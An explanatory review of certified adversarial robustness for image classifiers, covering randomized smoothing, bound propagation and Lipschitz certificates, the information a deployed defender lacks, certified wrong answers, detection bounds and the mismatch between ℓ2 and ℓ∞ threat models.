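# How the assumptions behind robustness certificates fail in deployed machine learning systems

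## What does a robustness certificate promise?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine learning model's answer for a particular input would stay the same under any change to that input smaller than a stated size. Researchers began to look for such proofs because trained models are easy to mislead. An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs will often mislabel one that somebody has deliberately changed, even when the change is too slight for a person to notice. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

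People who work on robustness certificates disagree about how much the certificates protect deployed systems. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, argue that models in security-critical work must at least resist small changes to their inputs, and that certification is the way to establish this. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suspect that today's guarantees provide "more security theater than actual security". Both groups accept the mathematics. Judging how much it helps in deployed systems requires knowing what the proofs establish.

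### From adversarial examples to certificates

The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2015 and Mangal and colleagues reprint. A classifier labels the original "panda". Adding a faint pattern of noise leaves the picture looking the same to a person but changes the classifier's label to "gibbon". Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that random noise that weak seldom changes a label. The attacker instead computes the pattern, usually with the same gradient calculations that trained the model. These show how to change each pixel slightly to raise the score of a wrong class.

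The first defences were empirical. The most successful, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples and trains the model to label them correctly. This does not guarantee that any given answer is safe from attack. Testers can only report that particular attacks failed, and stronger attacks soon broke many published defences. A certificate is meant to end this cycle by ruling out every attack of a given kind, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

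Such a proof requires a threat model, which states what the attacker can change, by how much, and what they know. In the usual threat model, the attacker can change every value in the input, in any pattern, as long as the size of the change, measured by a norm, stays within a limit ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The proof covers every change within the limit, so it holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the model.

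Researchers usually scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so the full range corresponds to 255 steps of brightness on a screen. On this scale, an ℓ2 change of 1.0 can move one value by all 255 steps, 100 values by about 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by about 8 steps each. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, each value moves by about two-thirds of a step.

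A certificate for classifier f at input x, with certified radius r, is a proof that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance r of x, measured in the chosen norm. The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that f labels differently. That distance may be much larger than r. A certifier is sound if it never issues a false certificate, and complete if it also finds a counterexample whenever one exists within the radius. Complete certification is NP-complete for ordinary neural networks, so in practice the running time can grow very quickly with network size. Most methods therefore guarantee only soundness and sometimes fail to certify an input that is safe.

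Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being certifiable are separate properties. A model may be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. For a simple linear classifier, the distance from an input to the decision boundary can be calculated exactly, but if that distance is tiny, the certificate is correct but nearly useless.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing was the first certification method to work on large image models. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) introduced the formula still used for the certified radius. Two earlier groups had proved smaller radii for the same procedure.

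Randomized smoothing starts from any existing classifier, called the base classifier. The defender makes many copies of the input and adds fresh random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, to every value of every copy. The base classifier labels each noisy copy, and the most common label is the answer. This procedure is itself a classifier, called the smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to it, not to the base classifier.

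The vote yields a proof because an attacker who moves the input by some amount δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old cloud and the new one mostly overlap, so the vote cannot change much. The proof makes this exact by asking for the worst case. Suppose there are two classes and the winner's share of the vote is pA. Among all conceivable base classifiers that give this share at x, the one that loses most when the cloud moves has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the move. For that classifier the winner's share after the move is

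Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of the change, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The share stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). With more than two classes, let pB be the share of the runner-up, and the certified radius becomes

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.95 and pB = 0.05, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.645 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.645, so r = 0.25 × 3.29, or about 0.82. If pA were 0.6 and pB were 0.4, the radius would drop to about 0.13. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula cannot be improved without knowing more about the base classifier, because for any change larger than r, some base classifier with the same vote shares has a smoothed answer that flips.

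In practice nobody knows pA exactly, since that would take infinitely many copies. The defender instead counts votes and computes a lower confidence bound, usually the Clopper–Pearson bound, which the true share exceeds with high probability. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to pick the likely winner, then 100,000 fresh copies to bound its share with 99.9 per cent confidence, and set pB to one minus that bound. If the bound does not exceed one half, the program abstains and returns no answer. For the same vote share, more copies give a larger radius. A count of 95,000 votes out of 100,000 gives a lower bound of about 0.948 and, at σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.81. The same 95 per cent share from only 100 copies gives a bound of about 0.84 and a radius of 0.51.

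Sampling also limits the radius, however good the classifier is. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, that label's true share pA could be slightly below 1, because a class with share pA wins all n votes with probability pAⁿ. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the defender can rule out only shares for which this probability is under 0.001, so the best available lower bound on pA is 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100,000 that is about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of it is about 3.8. No input can therefore receive a radius above 3.8σ, which is 1.9 when σ = 0.5. The limit rises very slowly with more copies, since a radius of 4σ takes roughly 220,000 copies and 5σ about 24 million. Raising σ also raises the limit, but the added noise makes the base classifier err more often and the vote less lopsided.

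This sampling is slow. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds on one graphics processor to certify one image from ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. *RRISE* (2026) gives a total of over 1,500 processor-hours for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which fits that rate. Later versions are often slower per copy because they clean each copy with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise, before an ordinary classifier labels it. The proof still holds because the diffusion model and the classifier together count as the base classifier. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) timed one elaborate method of this kind at 52 minutes for a single ImageNet image, with only 10,000 copies. They trained one network to do the cleaning and labelling in a single step, which reduced computation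 about 85-fold on average compared with diffusion-based methods and raised certified accuracy.

The type of noise determines which norm the certificate covers. Normally distributed noise suits ℓ2, and *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) tabulates the alternatives, such as Laplace noise for ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes. Under normal noise, an ℓ2 radius must be divided by the square root of the number of input values to give an ℓ∞ radius. For an image with 150,528 values the divisor is about 388, so the radius of 0.82 from the worked example guarantees only about half a brightness step per value if the attacker can change them all.

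### Bound propagation and Lipschitz certificates

Bound propagation certifies an input without using random noise. It replaces each input value with the interval of values an attacker could give it, then computes, layer by layer, intervals that contain every value the network's internal units could take. If the resulting output bounds show that no other class could overtake the predicted one, the input is certified. Plain intervals quickly become too wide because they ignore how units depend on one another. Suppose two inputs each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, one unit computes the first minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and each outputs zero when its result is negative. Each output lies between 0 and 0.2, so interval arithmetic bounds their sum at 0.4. The true maximum is 0.2, since the two differences cannot both be positive. Tighter methods track linear or quadratic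 constraints between units, but they need more computation. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) place a new method between linear relaxations, which need less computation, and semidefinite ones, which need more. They test it on small networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. According to Cullen and colleagues, the time and memory that bound propagation needs grow with the size of the model, the network usually needs special training to give useful bounds, and many network designs are not supported.

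Lipschitz certificates shift the effort to designing the network. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If a classifier's scores have a known constant L in the ℓ2 norm, the certified radius is the gap between the winning score and the runner-up, divided by L√2. One run of the network gives the scores, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation. Getting a small and reliable L is harder. One can multiply the constants of the separate layers, but in an ordinary network the product is so large that the radius is nearly zero. Designers therefore constrain every layer to have constant 1 and train the network to produce wide gaps. Brau and colleagues show the difference on one CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary network has a gap of 10.2, which disappears within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with constant 1 has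 a certified radius of about 0.24. The constraint reduces accuracy and limits the choice of designs. Attention, the mechanism at the core of language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network built on attention, with certificates as large as those of convolutional image networks.

### Certifying a test set and certifying an input in use

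Developers and deployers can use any of these methods at two points. Before release, a developer can run the method over a test set whose correct labels are known. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least some chosen r. If certified accuracy is 64 per cent at r = 1.0, no attacker who stays within 1.0 can push accuracy on those test inputs below 64 per cent. Because this figure is an average, developers can use it to estimate certified accuracy on future inputs of the same sort, but not to tell which of those inputs are safe.

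After release, a deployer can run the method on each input as it arrives and have the system abstain when the radius is too small. This gives a proof about that input, but the deployer has no label to check the answer against. Mangal and colleagues separate the two uses because researchers often write "certified defense" without saying which one they mean. Computation time largely determines whether the second use is practical. A Lipschitz network can certify every input as part of its normal operation. A smoothed classifier is fast only if it uses few noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues could return an answer in 0.15 seconds from 100 copies, but 100 copies can never support a radius above 1.5σ. With 100 copies, their program also abstained on 12 per cent of ordinary ImageNet images, against 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker can raise the abstention rate without leaving the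 certified radius by pushing the vote close to a tie.

### What current methods achieve

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of a sample of 500 ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and 37 per cent at 1.0. Results have since improved a great deal. The table below takes its randomized smoothing results from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) and its Lipschitz network results from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). All radii are in the ℓ2 norm. "Clean accuracy" is the same model's accuracy with no attacker.

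| Data | Method | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 0.5 | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 1.0 | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
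| ImageNet | Smoothing | 0.5 | 79% | 74% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 1.0 | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 2.0 | 68% | 40% |

Smoothing is far ahead on ImageNet, at least in published results, but Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so the standard error on a figure like 64 per cent is about five points. Their gain over earlier smoothing work came from the cleaning step. The diffusion model estimates the noise imperfectly, so the classifier receives images slightly unlike those it trained on, and they retrained it on the worst of these errors. For CIFAR-10 they used a fairly small base classifier to keep the comparison with older methods fair, so those figures probably understate what smoothing can do there.

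The Lipschitz radius is certain, given exact arithmetic, whereas the smoothing radius has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of error per input. That would allow as many as a thousand false certificates in a million inputs, which Hu and colleagues regard as too many for security-critical uses. Others may find that error rate small compared with the 36 per cent of images that get no useful certificate. Hu and colleagues' own networks give up accuracy for certainty. Even with two billion parameters, their ImageNet model trained for a radius of 1.0 correctly classifies only 41 per cent of unaltered images.

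### The conditions on the proof

A higher number in the last column makes a deployed system safer only if three conditions hold. First, the attacker's change has to be of the kind and size that the proof assumes. An ℓ2 certificate at radius 0.5 gives no assurance against a change of size 0.6, and generally none against a rotation of the image, since a small rotation changes many pixel values at once. Second, the certified answer has to be right, because a model that gives a wrong answer with high confidence can receive a certificate for that answer. Third, the software that issues the certificate has to do what the proof describes, but the theorems concern exact real numbers and computers work with rounded ones.

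## What must a defender know for the promise to count as security?

A certified model gives the defender an answer and a radius for each input. Whether these protect anything depends on facts that no certifier supplies, which Cullen and colleagues call oracle information. The most important are the true label, the input before any alteration, and the attacker's norm and budget.

An experimenter has all of these from the start, and a defender has none of them.

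| Information | In an experiment | In use |
|---|---|---|
| True label | Comes with the test set | Nobody has it when the answer goes out, or there would be no need for a classifier |
| Unaltered input | The experimenter starts from it | The attacker may have it; the defender has only what arrives |
| Norm and budget | The experimenter sets them | The attacker picks them; the defender has to guess |

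In a typical threat model, such as the one in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), the attacker has the model's parameters and the clean input and lacks only the random noise that the defender will draw.

The defender can certify only the received input, not the original, so the certificate must cover the changes that would turn the received input back into the original. This makes no difference for ℓ2 distance, which is the same in both directions. But if an attacker can insert words into a text, the original is a few deletions away from the received text, so the defender needs a certificate against deletions. A proof that the clean text resists insertions may be correct, but the defender does not have the clean text.

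Sometimes a defender cannot confirm the certificate for any image that has been successfully attacked. In a patch attack, the attacker can change every pixel inside one small square of an image. One family of defences covers parts of the image with masks and certifies the image if the model gives the true label under every pair of masks. A deployed system has no true label, so it has to compare the model's answers on the masked versions with its answer on the received image. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that this check always fails when a patch on a certifiable image has changed the model's answer. One of the masks covers the patch completely, which leaves the same picture as masking the clean image in that place, so the model returns the original label instead of its answer for the patched image. The defence still recovers the correct label, but the defender cannot tell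 that the guarantee holds for this image. The paper's own method applies different checks to images that look clean and images that look patched. On ImageNet, with a patch size of 16 pixels, it reaches 35.1 per cent certified accuracy on patched images, where the best earlier method fails completely. It still assumes a single patch of limited size.

### Certified wrong answers

The missing label matters even when nobody is attacking. By Cullen and colleagues' Theorem 1, a certificate of a given size may belong to a right answer or a wrong one, so a defender can't tell from having a certificate whether someone has attacked the input.

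One example is a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class with probability 0.75. With two classes and σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every input a radius of 0.34, even a blank image. These certificates are all true, because the smoothed prediction never changes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, the classifier would be right only 10 per cent of the time. Measuring certified accuracy would reveal this before deployment, but only a tester with labels can do that.

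Useful classifiers have a milder form of the same problem. Zargarbashi and colleagues ran randomized smoothing on 2,048 ImageNet images with two models. One is ResNet-50, a standard image network, and the other is a larger vision transformer with a diffusion model that cleans its input. They reported the share of images that received a certificate and the share that received one and were classified correctly. The difference is the share that received a certificate for the wrong label.

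| Model | Radius | Certified | Certified and right | Certified and wrong | Errors among certified answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 11.3% | 17% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 54.7% | 47.6% | 7.0% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | 4.4% | 10% |
| Transformer | 0.25 | 79.0% | 55.2% | 23.7% | 30% |
| Transformer | 0.50 | 68.4% | 51.6% | 16.8% | 25% |
| Transformer | 0.75 | 59.8% | 48.2% | 11.6% | 19% |

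These figures involve no attacker. Some of the errors are probably harmless, since ImageNet has many near-identical classes, such as similar breeds of dog. The error rate falls as the radius grows, so a large radius is some evidence that the answer is right. But the transformer, which certifies more images and gets more of them right, also has more errors among its certified answers.

The 99.9 per cent confidence attached to smoothing is also easy to misread. It is the confidence that the returned label is the smoothed classifier's true majority choice, not that the label is correct. At that confidence level, Cohen and colleagues' predictions from 100 noisy copies labelled 65 per cent of ImageNet images correctly and 23 per cent incorrectly.

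An attacked input can also receive a certificate, sometimes with a larger radius than the original's. Suppose the original lies 0.3 from the decision boundary of a linear classifier, and the attacker moves it 0.9 directly across the boundary. The attacked input is then 0.6 past the boundary, so its certified radius is 0.6. A defender who requires a radius of 0.5 will reject the original and accept the attack. The Shadow Attack does this to real photographs, with changes that are large in ℓ2 but look natural.

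### What holds against a bounded attacker

Cullen and colleagues concede one case. If the defender knows that the attacker stays within ε in the certified norm, the model's answer cannot have changed. Mangal and colleagues build their defence of certification on this case. They consider a model F with a sound check at radius ε, which answers when the check passes and abstains otherwise. Their Theorem 5.4 states that whenever this model answers, the input is not an adversarial example. With z for the received input and x for the original, the proof takes three lines:

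1. The check passed at z, so F(x′) = F(z) for every x′ within ε of z.
2. The attacker moved x by at most ε, so x lies within ε of z.
3. Therefore x is one of the inputs in line 1, and F(x) = F(z).

The defender does not need to see x, but line 2 is an assumption about a person, and the defender cannot confirm it from the received input.

The two theorems are compatible. In the linear example the attacker moved the input by 0.9, so line 2 is false for ε = 0.5. An attacker who moved it by at most 0.5 could get at most 0.2 past the boundary, so the check would fail. In general, if an attack changes the model's answer and the altered input still has a certified radius r, the attacker must have moved the input by more than r.

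The theorems also use different standards of success. Mangal and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input whose label differs from the original's, while Cullen and colleagues ask whether the label is correct. If the model mislabels the original, it can give the altered version the same wrong label, with a certificate, and Theorem 5.4 still holds. Attackers who choose their own originals can exploit this by uploading unaltered banned pictures until a moderation model approves one. These uploads fall within any perturbation budget because the change has size zero.

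Cullen and colleagues argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a certifier currently gives, while Mangal and colleagues note that a failed check guarantees nothing. Both claims are right, because they concern different inferences. Against a bounded attacker, every attack that changes the answer fails the check, so a defender should look for attacks among the failures. But many unaltered inputs fail too, 35 per cent of them for the ResNet at a radius of 0.25, so a failure is weak evidence of an attack.

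Cullen and colleagues also allow that attacked inputs may tend to have small certified radii, though they call this a heuristic without theoretical backing. They are right about the lack of backing if the attacker is unbounded. If the attacker has a budget of ε, Theorem 5.4 does back the heuristic, because any input whose answer the attacker has changed must have a certified radius below ε.

### From one input to a population

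Certified accuracy is a floor under the model's accuracy on a test set when the attacker is bounded, and under some assumptions it is also a floor for future inputs. Let D be the distribution of unaltered inputs, and let D′ be what arrives after an attacker has changed each of them by at most ε, in any way at all. Mangal and colleagues' Theorem 5.3 is that

accuracy on D′ ≥ certified accuracy on D at radius ε.

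If the model labels an original input correctly and certifies it at ε, the attacker cannot change the model's answer. If the attacker also cannot change the true label, the answer stays correct, and the input counts towards accuracy on D′ whatever happens to the other inputs.

The theorem assumes that no change of size ε alters the correct label of any input that occurs in D. Mangal and colleagues also assume that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart, which makes the first assumption possible. They consider both assumptions mild and cite measurements on standard image datasets. This seems right for small changes to photographs, but the assumptions must eventually fail as ε grows, because a large enough change turns a picture of one thing into a picture of another.

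A developer also has to estimate certified accuracy on D from a finite test set. Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. With 10,000 test inputs, the estimate is within about 2 percentage points of the truth at 99.9 per cent confidence. With the 500 ImageNet images that Cohen and colleagues certified, the margin at the same confidence is about 9 points.

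This calculation requires that the test inputs come from D and that the developer did not use them to choose the model. Both conditions are easy to break. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness varies between networks that differ only in their random seed, and that this variation is larger than most published improvements. Seeds that did better than average on one test set sometimes lost their lead on a second. A developer who trains ten networks and reports the best one's certified accuracy will therefore tend to overstate it. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) warns that high certified accuracy does not generally carry over to inputs from a strongly shifted distribution, even if the attacker keeps to the same norm and radius.

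A defender who relies on the population theorem has to know where clean inputs come from, as well as the attacker's budget. Zargarbashi and colleagues use the same knowledge to reduce the computation needed for certification. They replace the usual check with a single noisy run of the network, and set its threshold using a few hundred unlabelled inputs from the deployment distribution. The guarantee then holds on average, with at most 5 per cent of future inputs approved after an attacker has changed their answer. At a radius of 0.14, the single-run check on the ResNet approved 56 per cent of images, against 70 per cent for ordinary smoothing. They state that the 5 per cent can be exceeded for particular classes, and that the attacker must not control which clean inputs arrive, as the uploader with the folder of banned pictures does.

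### A stream of 1,000 inputs

The following numbers are invented, but they are close to real ones. A defender receives 1,000 inputs and checks each at ε = 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. The check passes for 700 and fails for 300. Somebody with the true labels could see that 600 of the 700 certified answers are right and 100 are wrong. (The ResNet on ImageNet, at the smaller radius of 0.14, would give 561 certified and right, 140 certified and wrong, and 299 uncertified.)

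The defender sees only the 700 and the 300. If the stream resembles the developer's test set, the defender can expect roughly one certified answer in seven to be wrong, but cannot tell which ones. The only clue is the radius, since answers with larger radii are somewhat less likely to be wrong, as in the ResNet and transformer results.

If some of the inputs came from an attacker whose changes never exceed 0.5, then by Theorem 5.4 each of the 700 answers is the one the model would have given for the original input. The attacker has therefore caused none of the 100 errors, which the model would have made anyway. Any attack that did change an answer is among the 300 abstentions, mixed in with ordinary inputs that lie near a decision boundary. What the attacker gains from it depends on what the system does when it abstains. If the system sends the input to a human reviewer, the attacker has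 taken up some of the defender's time. If it lets the input through, the attacker gains as much from the abstention as from a wrong answer.

The attacker can also make the system abstain. For Lipschitz networks, and for smoothing apart from sampling error, moving an input by some distance reduces its certified radius by at most that distance. An original with a radius of at least 1.0 will therefore still pass the check at 0.5 after an attack of size 0.5, but an original with a radius of 0.6 may not. If the system abstains whenever the check fails, the defender needs originals certified at twice the attacker's budget to guarantee a correct answer, and not merely the absence of a changed one. For the ResNet and a budget of 0.25, the population theorem guarantees correct answers on about 54 per cent of inputs if the system answers everything. If it abstains whenever the check fails, the guarantee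 covers only about 48 per cent.

Without the bound, the defender still sees 700 and 300, and all the certificates are still valid. Each of the 700 answers would be the same for any input within 0.5 of the one that arrived, but the original may be further away. The 100 errors could be ordinary mistakes or attacks of size 0.8, and the certificates would look the same either way. The defender cannot even rule out 100 right answers and 600 wrong ones, since an attacker who supplies most of the stream and ignores the budget could cause that.

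Raising ε covers stronger attackers but makes the check harder to pass. For the transformer, raising it from 0.25 to 0.75 reduces the share of certified images from 79 to 60 per cent. The defender still has to assume an attacker's budget, whatever the value of ε.

### Could the defender detect attacks instead?

A defender might leave the classifier alone and add a detector that rejects attacked inputs. Tramèr (2022) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that this is not much easier than classifying those inputs correctly, even though a detector doesn't have to work out the correct label.

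Tramèr calls a detector robust on an input at distance ε if it labels the clean input correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects. The requirement on the clean input rules out a detector that rejects everything. He turns any robust detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. The classifier runs the detector on its input and returns the label if there is one. If the detector rejects, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 for one the detector accepts and returns the detector's label for it.

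Suppose an attacker moves a clean input x by at most ε/2, to z, and the detector rejects z. A search of the points within ε/2 of z is certain to find one the detector accepts, because x is among them and the detector accepts x. Any point the search finds is within ε of x. The detector is robust on x at that distance, so any label it gives there is correct. The same argument shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

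The search is far too slow for this classifier to be practical with a neural network, but Tramèr uses it to judge whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. He took 14 published detectors, converted each claim at distance ε into the classifier it implies at ε/2, and compared that with the best classifiers then known. For 12 of the 14, the implied classifier was better, often by a wide margin. The claimed robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 detector was 75 per cent against ℓ2 changes up to 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75 per cent robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best actual classifier reached 30 per cent. A detector for MNIST digits was said to be robust up to an ℓ2 distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of a different class, so an attacker could usually replace one digit with another.

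This is only a plausibility argument, because an inefficient classifier could conceivably be much more robust than an efficient one. Tramèr doubts this, because the evidence suggests that a lack of training data, rather than computation, limits robust classifiers, and his construction needs no extra data. By the time he wrote, stronger attacks had already completely broken many of these detectors, which supports his argument. Most of their designers had tested them only against fixed attacks not adapted to the detector.

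Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. This is the usual certify-or-abstain rule with an ideal certifier. It is consistent with Theorem 5.4, which allows only half that protection, because Tramèr counts only originals that the classifier labels correctly and robustly at ε/2. For such an original, the point halfway to the attacked input lies within ε/2 of both, so if the check passes, both must have the same label. For other originals, the attacked input can pass with a changed label. The defender cannot see the original, so they cannot tell which accepted answers have the wider protection. A developer can claim protection at ε for a share of the population, but a deployer looking at one accepted answer can rely only on ε/2.

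Certified results from that period closely match the factor of two. The best certified classifier for CIFAR-10 reached 39 per cent robust accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37 per cent against changes of 8/255.

Newer detectors do better when their designers combine them with a robust classifier and test them against attacks that target both. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), an adversarially trained classifier resists such an attack on 55.9 per cent of inputs, and adding a detector raises this to 83.1 per cent. The combination would have reached 88.1 per cent if the detector's catches were independent of the classifier's mistakes, but the detector more often misses the inputs that fool the classifier. A stronger attack than the one the paper used could lower the 83.1 per cent figure.

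Certified detectors avoid that uncertainty but raise false alarms. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that an attacker with a limited budget cannot get far past the decision boundary. Any successful attack therefore leaves only a small gap between the top two scores, and the detector rejects inputs with a small gap. If the network is built to have a known Lipschitz constant, the detector provably catches every successful attack within the budget. For ordinary networks, the method has to estimate the constant near each input. On one such network for CIFAR-10, the detectors rejected every in-budget attack tested, but the proof covered only 62 to 82 per cent of those attacks.

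On the same type of network, with a budget of 0.5, one of the detectors also rejected 93.6 per cent of clean inputs. Adversarial training cut this to 32.2 per cent while the detector still caught at least 99 per cent of attacks. Even that rate is a heavy burden if attacks are rare, since a defender facing 10 attacks among 1,000 inputs would have to handle about 319 false alarms. The false-alarm rate can be much lower for smaller budgets. On a vision transformer with a budget of 0.1, the detector caught every attack and rejected 3.6 per cent of clean inputs.

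Zhang and colleagues state that the defender does not know whether an input is clean. Because the attacker's budget is also unknown, they have the defender choose ε and announce it as the level of protection offered. They make no claim about attackers who exceed ε.

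## How does the certified region compare with the changes an attacker can make?

A defender who certifies at radius ε must also choose a norm, but an attacker need not use the same one. Cullen and colleagues warn that an attacker can negate a certificate in one norm by switching to another. The protection that remains after the switch depends on the geometry of the two norms and is very small for large images.

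### Fitting a square inside a circle

An input with only two values is a point in a plane. The inputs within ℓ2 distance r of it fill a circle of radius r. The inputs within ℓ∞ distance s fill a square, because each value can change by up to s in either direction. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers every ℓ∞ change of size s only if the whole square fits inside the circle. The corners of the square are s√2 from the centre, so s can be at most r/√2, or about 0.71r.

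With d values, the square becomes a d-dimensional cube. Its faces are still only s from the centre, but its corners are s√d away, and an attacker who changes every value by s has moved to a corner. An ℓ2 radius of r therefore covers ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d. Theorem 2 of Cullen and colleagues gives the general rule. A certificate with ℓp radius r covers ℓq changes up to

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r,

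where 1/∞ counts as zero. For p = 2 and q = ∞ the exponent is −1/2, which gives r/√d. For p = ∞ and q = 2 the exponent is +1/2, so the minimum is 1 and the certificate covers ℓ2 changes up to r. That is the largest circle inside the square. Beyond the covered size, some changes lie outside the certificate.

On a 224 by 224 colour image, where √d is about 388, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 covers an ℓ∞ change of only 0.66 of a brightness step. Researchers commonly study attackers who can change every value by 8 or 16 steps. A change of 8 steps to every value has an ℓ2 size of 12.2, about six times the radius of 2.0 at which Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 40 per cent of ImageNet images. The gap is smaller for small images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers a change of 2.3 steps to every value, and a change of 8 steps has an ℓ2 size of 1.7.

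The next table applies the theorem to CIFAR-10 for three typical certificates.

| Certificate | Covers ℓ1 changes up to | Covers ℓ2 changes up to | Covers ℓ∞ changes up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 radius 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.018 | 0.08 steps |
| ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 steps |
| ℓ∞ radius 8 steps (0.031) | 0.031 | 0.031 | 8 steps |

The ℓ∞ certificate covers changes of up to 8 steps to all 3,072 values, but it gives no assurance if an attacker changes a single value by 9. Concentrated changes can also be large in ℓ2. Replacing a 32 by 32 patch, 2 per cent of a 224 by 224 image, can produce an ℓ2 change of 55. Defenders use separate certificates for such patches.

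### Can a different kind of noise close the gap?

Smoothing with 100,000 copies cannot certify an ℓ2 radius above 3.8σ. Using an ℓ2 certificate to cover ℓ∞ changes of 8 steps on a 224 by 224 image would therefore need noise with a standard deviation σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the whole range from black to white. In 2020 three groups proved that changing the noise cannot remove the √d factor for ℓ∞. Cohen and colleagues had suspected that suitable noise existed for norms in general, as Laplace noise does for ℓ1.

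*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that if a guarantee is to hold for every possible base classifier, the standard deviation of the noise must grow in proportion to √d for at least 99 per cent of the input values. Such a guarantee requires the distribution of noisy copies to overlap heavily with the same distribution after the attacker has shifted it. The noise must therefore spread along the direction of the shift over a distance comparable to the shift's length, which is ε√d when every value changes by ε. For any d, at least d/2 directions of such shifts are mutually perpendicular, and the noise has to be wide along all of them at once. With four values, for example, the directions (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) are mutually perpendicular.

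This gives the rate of growth but not the constant factor, since Blum and colleagues did not try to find the best constants. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives a tighter comparison for noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each input value. With vote shares of 0.95 and 0.05, its bound implies that such noise can certify at most 1.9 times the ℓ∞ radius that normal noise of the same variance certifies. Noise of a different shape might still help by making the vote more lopsided, but when Kumar, Levine and colleagues retrained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several shapes, the vote depended on the variance and hardly at all on the shape.

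A radius formula can omit the dimension d and still be subject to the limit. Hong and colleagues list a noise distribution whose ℓ∞ radius is λ log(1/(2(1 − pA))). The density of this noise depends only on its largest value, which in d dimensions is typically about dλ. Most of the image's values then receive noise of that order, so for a fixed radius the noise grows faster than √d.

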